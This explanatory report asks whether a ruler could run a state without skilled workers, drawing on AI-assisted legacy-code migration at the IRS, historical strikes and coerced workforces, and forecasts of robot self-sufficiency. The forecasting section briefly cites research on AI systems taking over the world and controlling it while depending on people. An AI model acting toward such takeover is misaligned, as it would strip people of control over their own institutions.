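The IRS gave up on an earlier replacement for its master file and started another, Customer Account Data Engine 2, in 2009. In April 2016 it set out to rewrite two of the master file's most complex programs from assembly language into Java, which far more programmers know. The two programs post transactions to people's accounts and settle what they owe.

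The new software had to produce the same results as the old. TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the tax agency's inspector general, describes how the team compared the two and sorted the differences. Some were mistakes in the new Java code, and others came from faulty logic or inconsistent data in the old system. The team left a third group alone as "acceptable differences" after checking that they wouldn't harm other systems.

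The new software also had to finish within three hours. It took 4.6 hours in one configuration and met the limit only after the team gave it more of the mainframe's capacity.

The IRS had planned to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before it began running the old and new systems side by side in April 2024. By September 2023 the team knew it would miss that target, and in November the chief information officer agreed to start anyway and fix defects during the run. Under the plan to switch in January 2025, the IRS would have relied on the new software in a peak filing season without a trial run at that time of year. Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024) reports that the IRS chose to wait until the season was over.

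The new software has been in regular use since mid-2025, nine years after the project began, but it replaced only two programs. The IRS has since converted several of the programs that prepare transactions for posting, and it still planned to move others out of assembly language in 2026 and 2027. It expected to spend about $316 million in fiscal year 2026 on its tax account systems, including those for businesses.

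This work went on while the agency was losing staff and money. Congress cut a fund for IRS improvements, including new technology, from $79.4 billion to $37.6 billion, according to TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025). In March 2025 the agency put 48 senior technology staff on leave. FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump* reports that by January 2026, 29% of the technology staff had left and the agency had moved another 13% to other work.

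The effects of the cuts are disputed. Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, told senators that they had done no harm and that the 2026 filing season was the most successful in history. But TIGTA (2026) found that the number of returns waiting in most key programs rose from 1.9 million to 2.4 million by the end of February. IRS managers said paper returns had piled up because programmers hadn't finished the necessary changes until mid-February. A large new tax law had given the programmers extra work, so the delay might have happened even with a full staff.

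The IRS kept processing returns with far fewer technology staff, which should encourage a ruler. But it still had more than half of that staff, and the losses may matter more at the next big change.

Bisignano now wants an "AI-first IRS," Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*. The agency hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount hardly changed, so about as many must have left.

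### How AI migrates old code

The Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions, has an even larger problem. Reader Supported News' *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, a reprint of a WIRED report, says the agency had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2016. Insurance Journal (2025) reports a whistleblower's allegation that the agency planned to replace its COBOL within weeks or months, and Slashdot's *AI Tackles Aging COBOL Systems as Legacy Code Expertise Dwindles* cites a Bloomberg report of a three-year, AI-assisted upgrade for $1 billion. The IRS spent nine years on two programs, so even a three-year schedule assumes that AI will speed up the work enormously.

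An AI migration usually has four steps:

1. **Read the code.** The AI system goes through the programs, the scripts that start them and the layouts of their files, and maps which program uses which data.
2. **Recover the rules.** It describes what the code does in plain language, such as "reduce the payment by half if the spouse also receives one." People who know the law can check these descriptions without knowing COBOL.
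3. **Translate.** A line-by-line translation is safer, but tends to produce Java that is as hard to follow as the original. Writing new code from the recovered rules gives a cleaner program and more chances to change its behavior by accident.
4. **Compare.** Both versions process the same records, and the AI system investigates every difference and corrects the new code.

AI has made the first three steps much cheaper. The IRS has used it to improve converted Java code, though the agency gives no error rate. In April 2025, Insurance Journal warned that AI models might invent answers about old code, so experienced engineers would have to oversee them for the foreseeable future. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the comparison step catches many incorrect translations, whether a person or an AI wrote them, but it doesn't catch invented explanations of why a rule exists.

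The errors that matter are the ones left after the comparison, and these depend on the test records. If a rule applies to a share $q$ of accounts, the chance that a test on $n$ randomly chosen accounts never uses it is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}$$

A test on 100,000 accounts has a 90% chance of missing a rule that applies to one taxpayer in a million. A test on all roughly 163 million taxpayers the IRS serves would include about 163 such cases. A state with complete records can therefore test rare cases very well. It can't test circumstances that don't appear in the records, such as a tax that starts next year. The IRS had a milder version of this problem, because its original schedule left no time to test the end-of-year cycles fully before the switch.

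Naur's claim that nobody can revive a dead program from its text now looks too strong. He compared seeing how a new demand resembles an old one to recognizing a face, which he thought nobody could reduce to rules. Machine learning systems now recognize faces without anyone writing those rules. Today's models can also explain unfamiliar code, answer questions about it and propose changes, which was Naur's test of whether a programmer has the theory. But no model can recover a reason that nobody recorded, so if the court ruling about the widows survives only in a retired official's memory, somebody has to ask the official.

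### Why video games are easier

404 Media reported in October 2026 that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, work that used to take volunteer teams years. This sounds harder than translating COBOL, because the hobbyists start with only machine instructions, while a tax agency usually has the original code.

But a rebuilt game can be tested almost perfectly. In the strictest form, the AI system writes source code for one small part of the game, compiles it with the compiler that the original developers used, and compares the result with the original, byte by byte. If the two match, that part will behave identically in every situation, including ones that nobody has tried. Otherwise, the AI system can try again thousands of times without taking up anyone's time.

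A tax agency can't use this test when it moves to a new language, because the machine instructions are supposed to be different. It has to compare the two programs' results, which checks only the cases it runs. The hobbyists also want an exact copy, bugs included, while a government usually wants to change something, and from then on the old program's output is no longer the right answer. The IRS's next stage, for example, is to process accounts in real time instead of in batches. Final balances might still be comparable, but the old system doesn't show what a taxpayer should see in between.

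### What people still have to decide

When a government replaces old software, somebody has to judge **which old behavior is a mistake**. Suppose a new tax program gives a different result from the old one for one account in 10,000. With 163 million accounts, that is 16,300 differences. An AI system could probably trace them to perhaps 50 causes and explain each one. A few people who know the tax law could then settle those 50 questions in several weeks. They wouldn't need to be programmers, and a ruler who could change the law by decree might need even fewer of them.

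Comparing old and new results doesn't help if people asked for the wrong thing. The IRS built a new link to send tax data to the Department of Education, but worked from incorrect requirements, which even a perfect translator would have followed. The link sent wrong information that may have affected 7.2 million student aid applications.

Switching a live service to a new system is risky because taxes and pensions can't stop for a month. John Koskinen, a former IRS commissioner, compared it to repairing a plane in flight (Nextgov/FCW, *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says*, 2024). If the new system fails after a week, staff have to return to the old one without losing that week's payments, so the IRS had to keep the old master file ready as a fallback. During a migration, a state needs people who know the old system and people who know the new one.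 A ruler who dismisses the COBOL programmers on the day of the switch also gives up the ability to return to the old system. AI could do much of this work too, but a ruler would take a large risk by letting the same AI system write the new code, approve it and delete the old version.

Officials answer for errors partly because the law requires it. American taxpayers have a right to challenge the IRS, and an official has to hear them. A ruler could abolish that right but would lose a good source of information about mistakes, since people who get the wrong pension are often the first to notice. The ruler would also want someone to explain why tax revenue had dropped or why a regiment hadn't been paid.

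AI has probably removed most of the need for people who can read COBOL, and it could remove the rest within a few years as agencies finish converting their code. People who know what the program is supposed to do are still hard to replace. A ruler needs far fewer of them than of mechanics, and can postpone needing any by leaving the rules unchanged.

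## What happened when skilled workers left, struck or were forced to stay

In several countries, large groups of skilled workers have left suddenly, or stayed only because someone forced them to.

### Northern Ireland's power stations, 1974

In May 1974, Northern Ireland had a new government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power. The Ulster Workers' Council, a group of Protestant trade unionists, called a general strike to bring it down. Shipyard and factory workers joined and armed paramilitary groups backed them, but the strike's effect came mostly from the people who ran the power stations.

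The strikers planned to cut off industry while generating enough electricity for homes and essential services, according to the socialist journal International Socialism. Power cuts began at 7 a.m. on the first day, May 15, and several large factories had closed by lunchtime (The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers’ Council strike*). After three days, power workers were supplying only about half of the electricity the province needed (NZPA-Reuter's *Northern Ireland facing chaos*). On May 21, Hume (1974), the minister responsible for electricity, told the assembly that only two power stations were still running, both at greatly reduced output.

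The British army had thousands of soldiers in Northern Ireland but few people who could run a power station. On May 27 it took over fuel supplies. *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014), an account by the socialist group Workers' Liberty, says the army ran into technical problems and at first moved less oil than the strikers' plan had allowed. Power workers then walked out of Ballylumford, the largest station, and left its technical staff to run it. The power-sharing government fell the next day, 13 days after the strike began.

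Electricity gave the strikers unusual power because nobody could store much of it. By supplying half the normal amount, they could also close factories without leaving their own supporters in the dark. But others also knew how to run the stations, since the technical staff kept Ballylumford going at least briefly. The British government could probably have trained replacements if it had been willing to accept months of blackouts. Software now does much of what operators did in 1974, so a similar strike would probably be weaker today.

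### Venezuela's oil company, 2002–2003

Oil workers have less immediate power than electricity workers, because customers can use stored oil for weeks. On December 2, 2002, much of the staff of PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, joined a general strike to force out President Hugo Chávez. Former employees quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez* (2003) said output had fallen from 3.2 million barrels a day to 340,000, and that outside companies with licenses produced half of that. The news agency IPS (2003) puts output on the worst days at 25,000 barrels.

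Chávez called in retirees and fired strikers. Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles* put the number fired at up to 12,000 of the company's 38,000 workers. By March the Los Angeles Times (2003) was reporting about 16,000, and later counts ran as high as 20,000. Even the strikers and independent analysts agreed that month that output was back to about 2 million barrels a day and rising. The company had recovered more than 60% of its earlier output in three and a half months, with over 40% of its workers gone.

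Some of the damage was harder to undo. Many old oil wells need constant injections of water, steam or gas to keep the oil flowing, and can permanently lose output if the injections stop. BNamericas' *Minister* reports that Venezuela's oil minister, Rafael Ramírez, said the strike had damaged wells of this kind. He put the strike's total cost at $12.8 billion and blamed sabotage, so he had a political reason to exaggerate.

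Independent estimates never showed output back at its old level for long, and by 2020 it was below 1 million barrels a day. Low investment and American sanctions caused much of the decline, so it's hard to say how much the dismissals contributed.

### The Afghan air force, 2021

Afghanistan had hardly any spare aircraft mechanics, whereas Venezuela could call on retired oil workers. The United States paid foreign contractors to do much of the Afghan air force's maintenance. SIGAR (2021), the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, described this dependence in a January 2021 audit for the Defense Department. Gannon's *Watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse ahead of U.S. pullout* (2022) reports that SIGAR warned in the audit that the air force would collapse without American aid, training and maintenance. The Diplomat's *SIGAR on the Unsustainability of the Afghan Air Force*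 (2022) adds that training had lagged mostly in support jobs, such as general engineering and financial management.

The switch from Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters to American UH-60 Black Hawks had made matters worse. Afghan mechanics could already do most of the maintenance on the Mi-17s, and might have been able to maintain their Soviet aircraft alone by 2019. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure* reports, from a later study by the inspector general, that the switch delayed self-sufficiency until at least 2030. In 2020, Afghans could do only about 40% of the maintenance themselves.

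The contractors left in the spring and summer of 2021. *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021) reports that 77% of the Black Hawks were ready to fly in April and May, but only 39% in June. For AC-208 light attack planes, the figure fell from 93% to 63%. If readiness is roughly the same as availability, the number of days a Black Hawk spent out of service for each day it was ready rose about fivefold:

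$$\frac{1-0.77}{0.77} \approx 0.30 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1-0.39}{0.39} \approx 1.56$$

The missing contractors were only part of the cause. As the Taliban advanced, Afghan crews flew their aircraft past the recommended limits to carry out 491 attacks in June. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog* reports that the inspector general blamed both the offensive and the withdrawal.

SIGAR found that the withdrawal also ended maintenance training at key regional airfields. It made other shortages worse, because the army relied on the overstretched air force to deliver its stockpiled weapons and supplies. Some units complained that they lacked ammunition, food and water.

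American specialists tried to coach Afghan mechanics by video from abroad, much as an AI system might. The government fell on August 15, too soon to tell how well this could have worked. About a month after contractors began leaving, more than a third of the Black Hawks were still ready to fly. The former BAE employee's estimate that Saudi jets could fly for only 7 to 14 days without contractors seems pessimistic by comparison, although the contractors left Afghanistan gradually.

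### American air traffic controllers, 1981

The US government coped much better with the loss of most of its air traffic controllers. On August 3, 1981, about 11,400 of 17,272 controllers went on strike, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Two days later, President Ronald Reagan fired those who had not returned and banned them from federal service for life.

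Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike kept the system running. Airways' *The PATCO Is Decertified* says that about half of flights were available at first. The safety board, which investigated in August and September, put capacity at 75% to 83% of the airlines' pre-strike schedules.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs the controllers, was able to reduce their workload by cutting thousands of flights and holding planes on the ground until their destinations had room. This inconvenienced passengers but did not endanger them. The FAA also had staff to spare. GAO told Congress that before the strike the agency had believed its 16,200 controllers were more than it needed, though counts of the workforce differ. The supervisors had been controllers, and the technicians who maintained the radars did not strike.

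Rebuilding the workforce took more than a decade. By 1987 the FAA had reached Congress's target of 15,000 controllers, but they were handling considerably more traffic than the larger workforce had before the strike (GAO, *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues*, 1987). In 1989 the FAA still had too few fully qualified controllers. GAO's *Aviation Safety* found that most controllers considered training in emergencies, bad weather and backup systems inadequate, and these are the rare situations that worried Bainbridge.

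In October 1991, ten years after the controllers' strike, GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) still found a shortage of about 700 controllers, with some of the busiest facilities well below their staffing standard. An FAA research report dates the full recovery to mid-1992. The government could wait nearly 11 years because the country could manage with fewer flights at first.

### Nuclear workers under occupation

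Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southeastern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, in March 2022 and needed its Ukrainian staff to stay. The staff kept generating electricity under occupation for six months, until the last working reactor shut down that September. All six reactors are now in cold shutdown, meaning their cooling water is below its normal boiling point.

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, pressed staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant to sign contracts with it. A source at Energoatom, the plant's Ukrainian operator, said Russia set several deadlines for taking a Russian passport and signing, after which anyone who refused could no longer come to work (SpaceWar). From February 1, 2024, the plant barred everyone still employed by Energoatom. Modern Power Systems' *Energoatom staff banned from ZNPP* describes the remaining workforce as former Energoatom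 employees who had taken Russian citizenship and signed contracts, plus people sent from Russia.

Some of the pressure on workers was violent. Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026) cites Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights group, which found that Russia had detained and abused at least 78 plant employees. One worker who had refused to cooperate died after being beaten in a police station. Energoatom has documented 14 employees in long-term detention, ten of them with prison sentences of 5 to 25 years. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026) said in September that repeated calls to release detained staff had achieved nothing.

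Most of the workforce left anyway. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has had inspectors at the plant since 2022, says it had about 11,500 employees before the war. In July 2026, Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, said that 4,300 people had contracts (RIA Novosti's *Персонала ЗАЭС достаточо для обеспечения безопасности, заявил Лихачев* (2026)). That is 37% of the prewar number, even with the newcomers included. The shortage may be smaller than this suggests, because the plant told the IAEA that Rosatom's plants normally have far fewer staff than Ukraine's.

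The two sides disagree about how many workers are qualified. Energoatom says only 22 of the plant's 159 licensed reactor operators remain. Likhachev says more than 460 employees have Russian permits and licenses, which probably cover other jobs besides reactor operator. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in April 2026 that the plant was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown."

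The shutdown makes the work much easier. The fuel still needs cooling, but it produces less and less heat. A common approximation is

$$\frac{P}{P_0} \approx 0.0622\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right]$$

where $P$ is the heat produced, $P_0$ the heat at full power, $t$ the number of seconds since the shutdown, and $T$ the number of seconds the reactor ran before it. A reactor like those at Zaporizhzhia produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power. If it has run for three years, it still produces about 32 megawatts an hour after shutdown, but only about half a megawatt four years later. Operators then have far longer to notice and correct a mistake, and nobody has to run the turbines.

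Within these limits, the plant has worked. IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025), which covers June to August 2025, found that each control room had at least three authorized people. Every emergency generator started on time in tests, and workers replaced a broken pump at one of the wells within a week. The plant had also retrained operators on simulators so they could work on all six reactors, not just their own, according to IAEA's *Update 211* (2024).

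Maintenance at Zaporizhia was less thorough than at a normal plant. Annual work on the emergency generators was late, reportedly because spare parts arrived slowly. At another time, the plant suspended scheduled maintenance on safety equipment because a backup power line was down, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Zaporizhia NPP still without back-up power*. Neither delay shows that workers were holding back. But security staff sometimes stopped inspectors from talking openly with the workers, so outsiders can't judge the workers' skill or willingness very well.

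The plant's worst problems in 2026 came from outside the site. It lost its only external power line on August 20 and ran on diesel generators until September 7. *Rosatom faces pressure abroad as Zaporizhzhia’s nuclear risks deepen* (Digges, 2026) reports that the last fuel delivery had come in March and that about ten days' supply was left. Operators cut the number of running generators from seven to two and ran the cooling pumps only some of the time. The plant refilled its tanks after the IAEA negotiated a local ceasefire. Ukrainian workers repaired the line, so Russia still needed crews from the country it was fighting, even though it controlled the workers inside the plant.

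The power line failed again on November 25, and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant had to rely on its diesel generators for the 28th time since the war began. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the plant turned off its heating to save fuel. New workers are hard to find so close to the front. On November 9 a drone killed one of the plant's electricians on his way to work (Katola, 2026, *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*).

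A workforce under heavy coercion has kept six reactors safe for more than four years, although Sharp thought that rulers could not get by on grudging compliance. But most of these workers live in the town next to the plant, which gave them a strong reason of their own to do the job well. A mechanic forced to repair police robots would have no such reason. Unlike most occupiers, Russia could also send experienced people, because its large nuclear industry runs similar reactors. Nobody has tried to restart a reactor, which would need secure power lines and much more cooling water than the plant has now. The case therefore can't show whether coerced workers would make difficult repairs to a working plant for years.

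### Why some systems kept working

| Case | Workers lost | First effects | Who filled in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1974 | Most power-station crews | Power cuts the same day, half of supply gone within three days | Technical staff, briefly | Government fell after 13 days |
| Venezuela, 2002–2003 | 12,000 to 20,000 of 38,000 | Oil output down about 90% or more within weeks | Retirees and remaining staff | Over 60% of output back after three and a half months |
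| Afghanistan, 2021 | Contractors who did over half of the maintenance | Share of Black Hawks ready to fly halved in about a month | Almost nobody | Government fell in August |
| United States, 1981 | 11,400 of 17,272 | About half of flights lost | Supervisors, military controllers and remaining staff | About 80% of capacity within two months, full staffing after nearly 11 years |
| Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | Over 60% of 11,500 | Less thorough maintenance | Staff from Russia and contractors | Reactors safe so far, but no electricity |

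The share of workers lost is a poor guide to the damage. The United States lost about two thirds of its air traffic controllers and did better than Venezuela, which lost at most about half of its oil workers.

**How quickly a system physically fails** matters more. A grid fails within seconds if generation doesn't match demand, and a helicopter in heavy use needs maintenance every few weeks or even days. A grounded airliner or a reactor that has been off for four years can be left much longer.

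**Substitutes** have to know the particular job. American supervisors had done the controllers' work before, but British soldiers had not run power stations. Foreigners had always done the work in Afghanistan, so there were no retired Afghan Black Hawk mechanics to call back.

**Spare parts** were less of a problem in these cases than the lack of people, perhaps because most of the cases ended within months. Parts shortages have begun to matter at Zaporizhzhia, where the strain has lasted for years, and they would probably affect a state under embargo sooner.

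**Tolerance for worse service** may be the factor a ruler can control best. The FAA allowed fewer flights, and Russia accepts a power plant that produces no power. The Afghan air force couldn't do less, because the Taliban determined how much fighting there was.

Five cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. They probably also overstate the usual dependence on skilled workers, because they are famous for being dramatic, and few people write about a utility that loses a fifth of its engineers and carries on. War, intimidation and alleged sabotage also did some of the damage. But the two general strikes were over within three months, and the two cases that lasted for years each involved a single workforce. A state that permanently lost its mechanics, line crews and chip engineers all at once would have a harder time.

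AI had no known part in any of these cases. Capable AI might have replaced many of the controllers and power-station operators, but it would have helped less with the Black Hawks, which needed trained mechanics and parts. However, a ruler who planned to replace workers with AI could choose when to do it, and could stockpile parts and train substitutes first. Chávez had to find replacements during a strike and still restored most of Venezuela's oil production within four months.

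## Forecasts of when machines could maintain themselves

A ruler who can choose when to replace workers needs to know when machines will be able to run without them. Forecasts range from a few years to never, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

### A stricter test than a ruler needs

Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if AI systems and their machines could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after everyone had died. The AI systems would need to be doing essential work already, not just be capable of it. If people were still running the power plants, the AI systems might fail when those people died, even if they could have run the plants themselves.

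Cotra chose this test because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and AI that killed everyone before it could pass the test would also destroy itself. A ruler needs much less, because the machines only have to keep working, not multiply, and some workers can stay. Cotra thinks AI systems themselves might control the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

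Her test is too easy for a ruler in one respect. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she says machines reach "adequacy" in an industry when they can produce anything at all without people, however slowly. A machine economy producing 5% of its old output might pass, but it would leave a ruler with blackouts.

A ruler would need a forecast of how many people will still be necessary at a given date. Cotra put today's number in the tens of millions. If it is 20 million, and a ruler could keep close control of 10,000 people, machines would have to take over 99.95% of the work, which means halving the number of people needed about 11 times.

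### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gave a median of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20 and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. If the number of people needed fell from 20 million to 10,000, it would halve about every 11 months over Cotra's ten years and about every four and a half years over Lee's 50.

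Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about robot bodies. Lee thinks that once somebody has a prototype with all the relevant human abilities, it will take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots, and he doesn't think the prototype is close. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but said repair costs were a separate problem and harder to predict. He compared this to Waymo, whose software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, when nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

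Lee also suspects that flesh has advantages over steel and plastic. People can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. Engineers can build airplanes, but not a mechanical bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real one. Cotra replied that very intelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and direct laboratory research toward tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Neither has much evidence about this route. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that people rarely work out how hard such technologies would be to develop.

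Lee's point about mines applies to all kinds of scattered work, such as logging, climbing telephone poles and threading cables through crawl spaces, so he doesn't believe a few thousand people could be enough. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these jobs together, much as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions from one broad course of training. Recent robot models carry skills over to new tasks, which supports her view, but nobody has shown this for repairs.

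Lee questioned whether chipmakers would profit much from automating specialists with **unwritten knowledge**, since a fab might not run much faster without them. Cotra answered that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helps build and staff new fabs is valuable. Samsung's plan for unmanned fabs suggests that she is right about the incentive to automate.

### From directed workers to robot factories

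*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates how fast physical production could grow once AI can do all the thinking. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

- Coaching brings average workers up to the level of the best, for about twice the output.
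- AI managers run every firm as well as the top firms, for about three times the output.
- Office workers who have lost their jobs to AI take up manual work, for about twice the output.

The product is 12, which they round to about 10. But the last gain comes from adding workers, so output per worker rises only sixfold. A ruler who wanted only today's output would still need a sixth of today's workers.

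Even six is probably too high. The top firms do well partly because they already have better workers and better machines, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of the benefit twice. Advice through an earpiece also can't make up for a missing machine. The biology novices who had AI help gained much less than a factor of two, although they used mid-2025 models.

In the second stage, robots build robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the number of robots would take to double in two ways. The first asks how long factories take to produce as much value as their own equipment is worth. American manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value (the note misprints both as billions):

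$$\text{doubling time} \approx \frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

They think AI management could speed this up two to four times, which gives a year or less.

The second method estimates how soon a robot would pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night gets three times as much done, and Davidson and Hadshar double that to account for skillful direction, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, the robot pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years to allow time for building new factories, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

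Both methods assume that robots can do every physical task as well as people, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about. The first method also assumes that factories put everything they make into more factories and that nothing wears out. It counts bakeries and paper mills, which don't make robots, and leaves out mines and power stations, which robots would need.

The second method is very sensitive to reliability. A robot that works 12 hours a day at an ordinary worker's pace does about $60,000 worth of work a year and takes 20 months to pay for itself, even before anyone builds a new factory. If robots wear out sooner than that, their population shrinks.

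Davidson and Hadshar give the doubling time as about a year in one place and a few years in another. The difference matters because they expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper. They think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If three is typical and the doubling time starts at one year, the first three doublings take three years and the next three take 18 months, for a total of four and a half years. If it starts at three years, the six doublings take more than 13 years.

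Carl Shulman, who researches the economics of advanced AI, expects even faster growth eventually. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he argues that a machine economy might copy all its parts every few months, since some complex organisms reproduce within days. That comparison may show what is physically possible, but it doesn't help predict when a robot will first be able to repair another unaided.

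### Ten million robots a year

Real sales offer a check on these numbers. In September 2026, 凤凰网 reports, IDC raised its forecast of humanoid shipments in 2030 by about half, to more than 750,000. From about 18,000 in 2025, that implies a doubling time of

$$\frac{5 \ln 2}{\ln(750{,}000 / 18{,}000)} \approx 0.93 \text{ years}$$

or about 11 months. If that trend continued after 2030, makers would ship 1.6 million robots in 2031, 7 million in 2033 and nearly 15 million in 2034, the first year above ten million. IDC's forecast from April 2026, of 510,000 in 2030, would put this in 2035. But if sales kept growing as fast as they did in the year to mid-2026, they would pass ten million in 2029.

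Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, advise against extrapolating from the recent growth in humanoid production, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They found that production would run short of precision reducers first. These are the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint, and existing suppliers make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

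If robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to surge, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Most of these jobs wouldn't need advanced skills. The estimates leave out robots that help to build other robots, which would speed up production later.

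Governments can also interrupt the trend. IDC estimates that American restrictions on foreign robots could cut U.S. humanoid robotics revenue by 58% (Ganglani, 2026, *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%*).

Forecasts of useful work are more cautious than forecasts of sales. In January, Gartner (2026) predicted that fewer than 20 companies would be using humanoids in regular production for manufacturing and supply chains through 2028. In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2030, half of new warehouses in developed countries would be designed to make people optional. The two forecasts are compatible if other kinds of robots do most of the work, as Lee expects.

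### How many of those robots would be working

Shipments overstate the useful workforce if robots wear out quickly. If production grows steadily, the number of robots that haven't yet worn out is

$$F = P\,\frac{1 - e^{-rL}}{r}$$

where $P$ is the number made per year, $L$ is a robot's lifespan in years, and $r$ is the growth rate, which is 0.746 on IDC's trend. The table takes $P$ as ten million and compares this with a fleet whose makers have stopped expanding:

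| Lifespan | Fleet while production is growing | Fleet after years at ten million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.2 million | 0.2 million |
| 3 months | 2.3 million | 2.5 million |
| 1 year | 7.0 million | 10 million |
| 5 years | 13.1 million | 50 million |
| 10 years | 13.4 million | 100 million |

When robot production is growing rapidly, most robots are new, so it hardly matters whether they will last five years or ten. A ruler could therefore fail to notice poor durability until production slowed.

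Robots also spend time waiting for repair. Suppose each one works 16 hours a day and breaks down every 500 working hours, or about once a month. About 94% of the fleet is available if a repair takes two days, but only about 69% if it takes two weeks, which would leave about 9 million of 13.1 million robots available.

If people have to do the repairs and each takes ten hours of skilled work, the fleet with two-day repairs needs about 800,000 full-time mechanics. If its robots run ten times as long between breakdowns, it needs about 85,000. If robots could do the repairs equally fast, they would use about 2% of the fleet's working time. Once robots could repair each other, the need for mechanics would fall from hundreds of thousands to almost none, though it might take years to get from the first such repair to robots that can fix every difficult fault.

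If robots lasted five years, IDC's trend would produce a fleet of 100 million during 2036, the year of Cotra's ten-year forecast. Production alone doesn't rule out her date. But the trend would have to continue for six years beyond IDC's forecast, despite shortages of parts and competent buyers, and the robots would have to be good enough to do the work.

### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

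Surveys of AI researchers give a wide range of dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor. Lee's median, around 2076, falls between them. But the researchers answered in 2023, before much of the recent progress. Their median for full automation was also 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and an estimate that changes so quickly is weak evidence for any particular date.

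AI software has recently improved faster than forecast. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most of the experts surveyed expected much slower progress than AI company leaders who warned of imminent superintelligence. AI models then did better on benchmarks than most of the panel's forecasters had expected in the near term, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

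Forecasts of useful robots have more often been too early than too late. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Lee made a smaller mistake in expecting Starship's delivery robots to be everywhere by now.

Other forecasts cover robot sales. Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports that the bank Morgan Stanley doubled its January forecast of 14,000 humanoid sales in China for 2026, then raised it again to 50,000. Counterpoint Research reports that the robot maker UBTECH raised its target for the year to 5,000, up from 2,000–3,000.

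If these errors continue, AI will be able to diagnose faults and direct repairs sooner than most people expect, but robots that can make the repairs will arrive later than their makers promise. Rulers would then depend for a long time on people who take directions from AI. However, software caused much of the delay in driverless cars. If software was also the main obstacle for other robots, as Cotra believes, past delays may lead forecasters to overestimate the next one.

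### What would settle the argument

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. She wants graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids companies make, and a map of the AI supply chain that counts the people at each step. He would look at robots' numbers, abilities, cost and repairability. Evidence from this report's other fields suggests some further tests:

| What to watch | Would favor Cotra | Would favor Lee |
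|---|---|---|
| Hands | Robots undo corroded bolts and connect cables they can't see | Robots improve mainly at folding, sorting and carrying |
| Breakdowns | Robots run for thousands of hours, and other robots fix them | Sales rise, but so does the number of robot mechanics |
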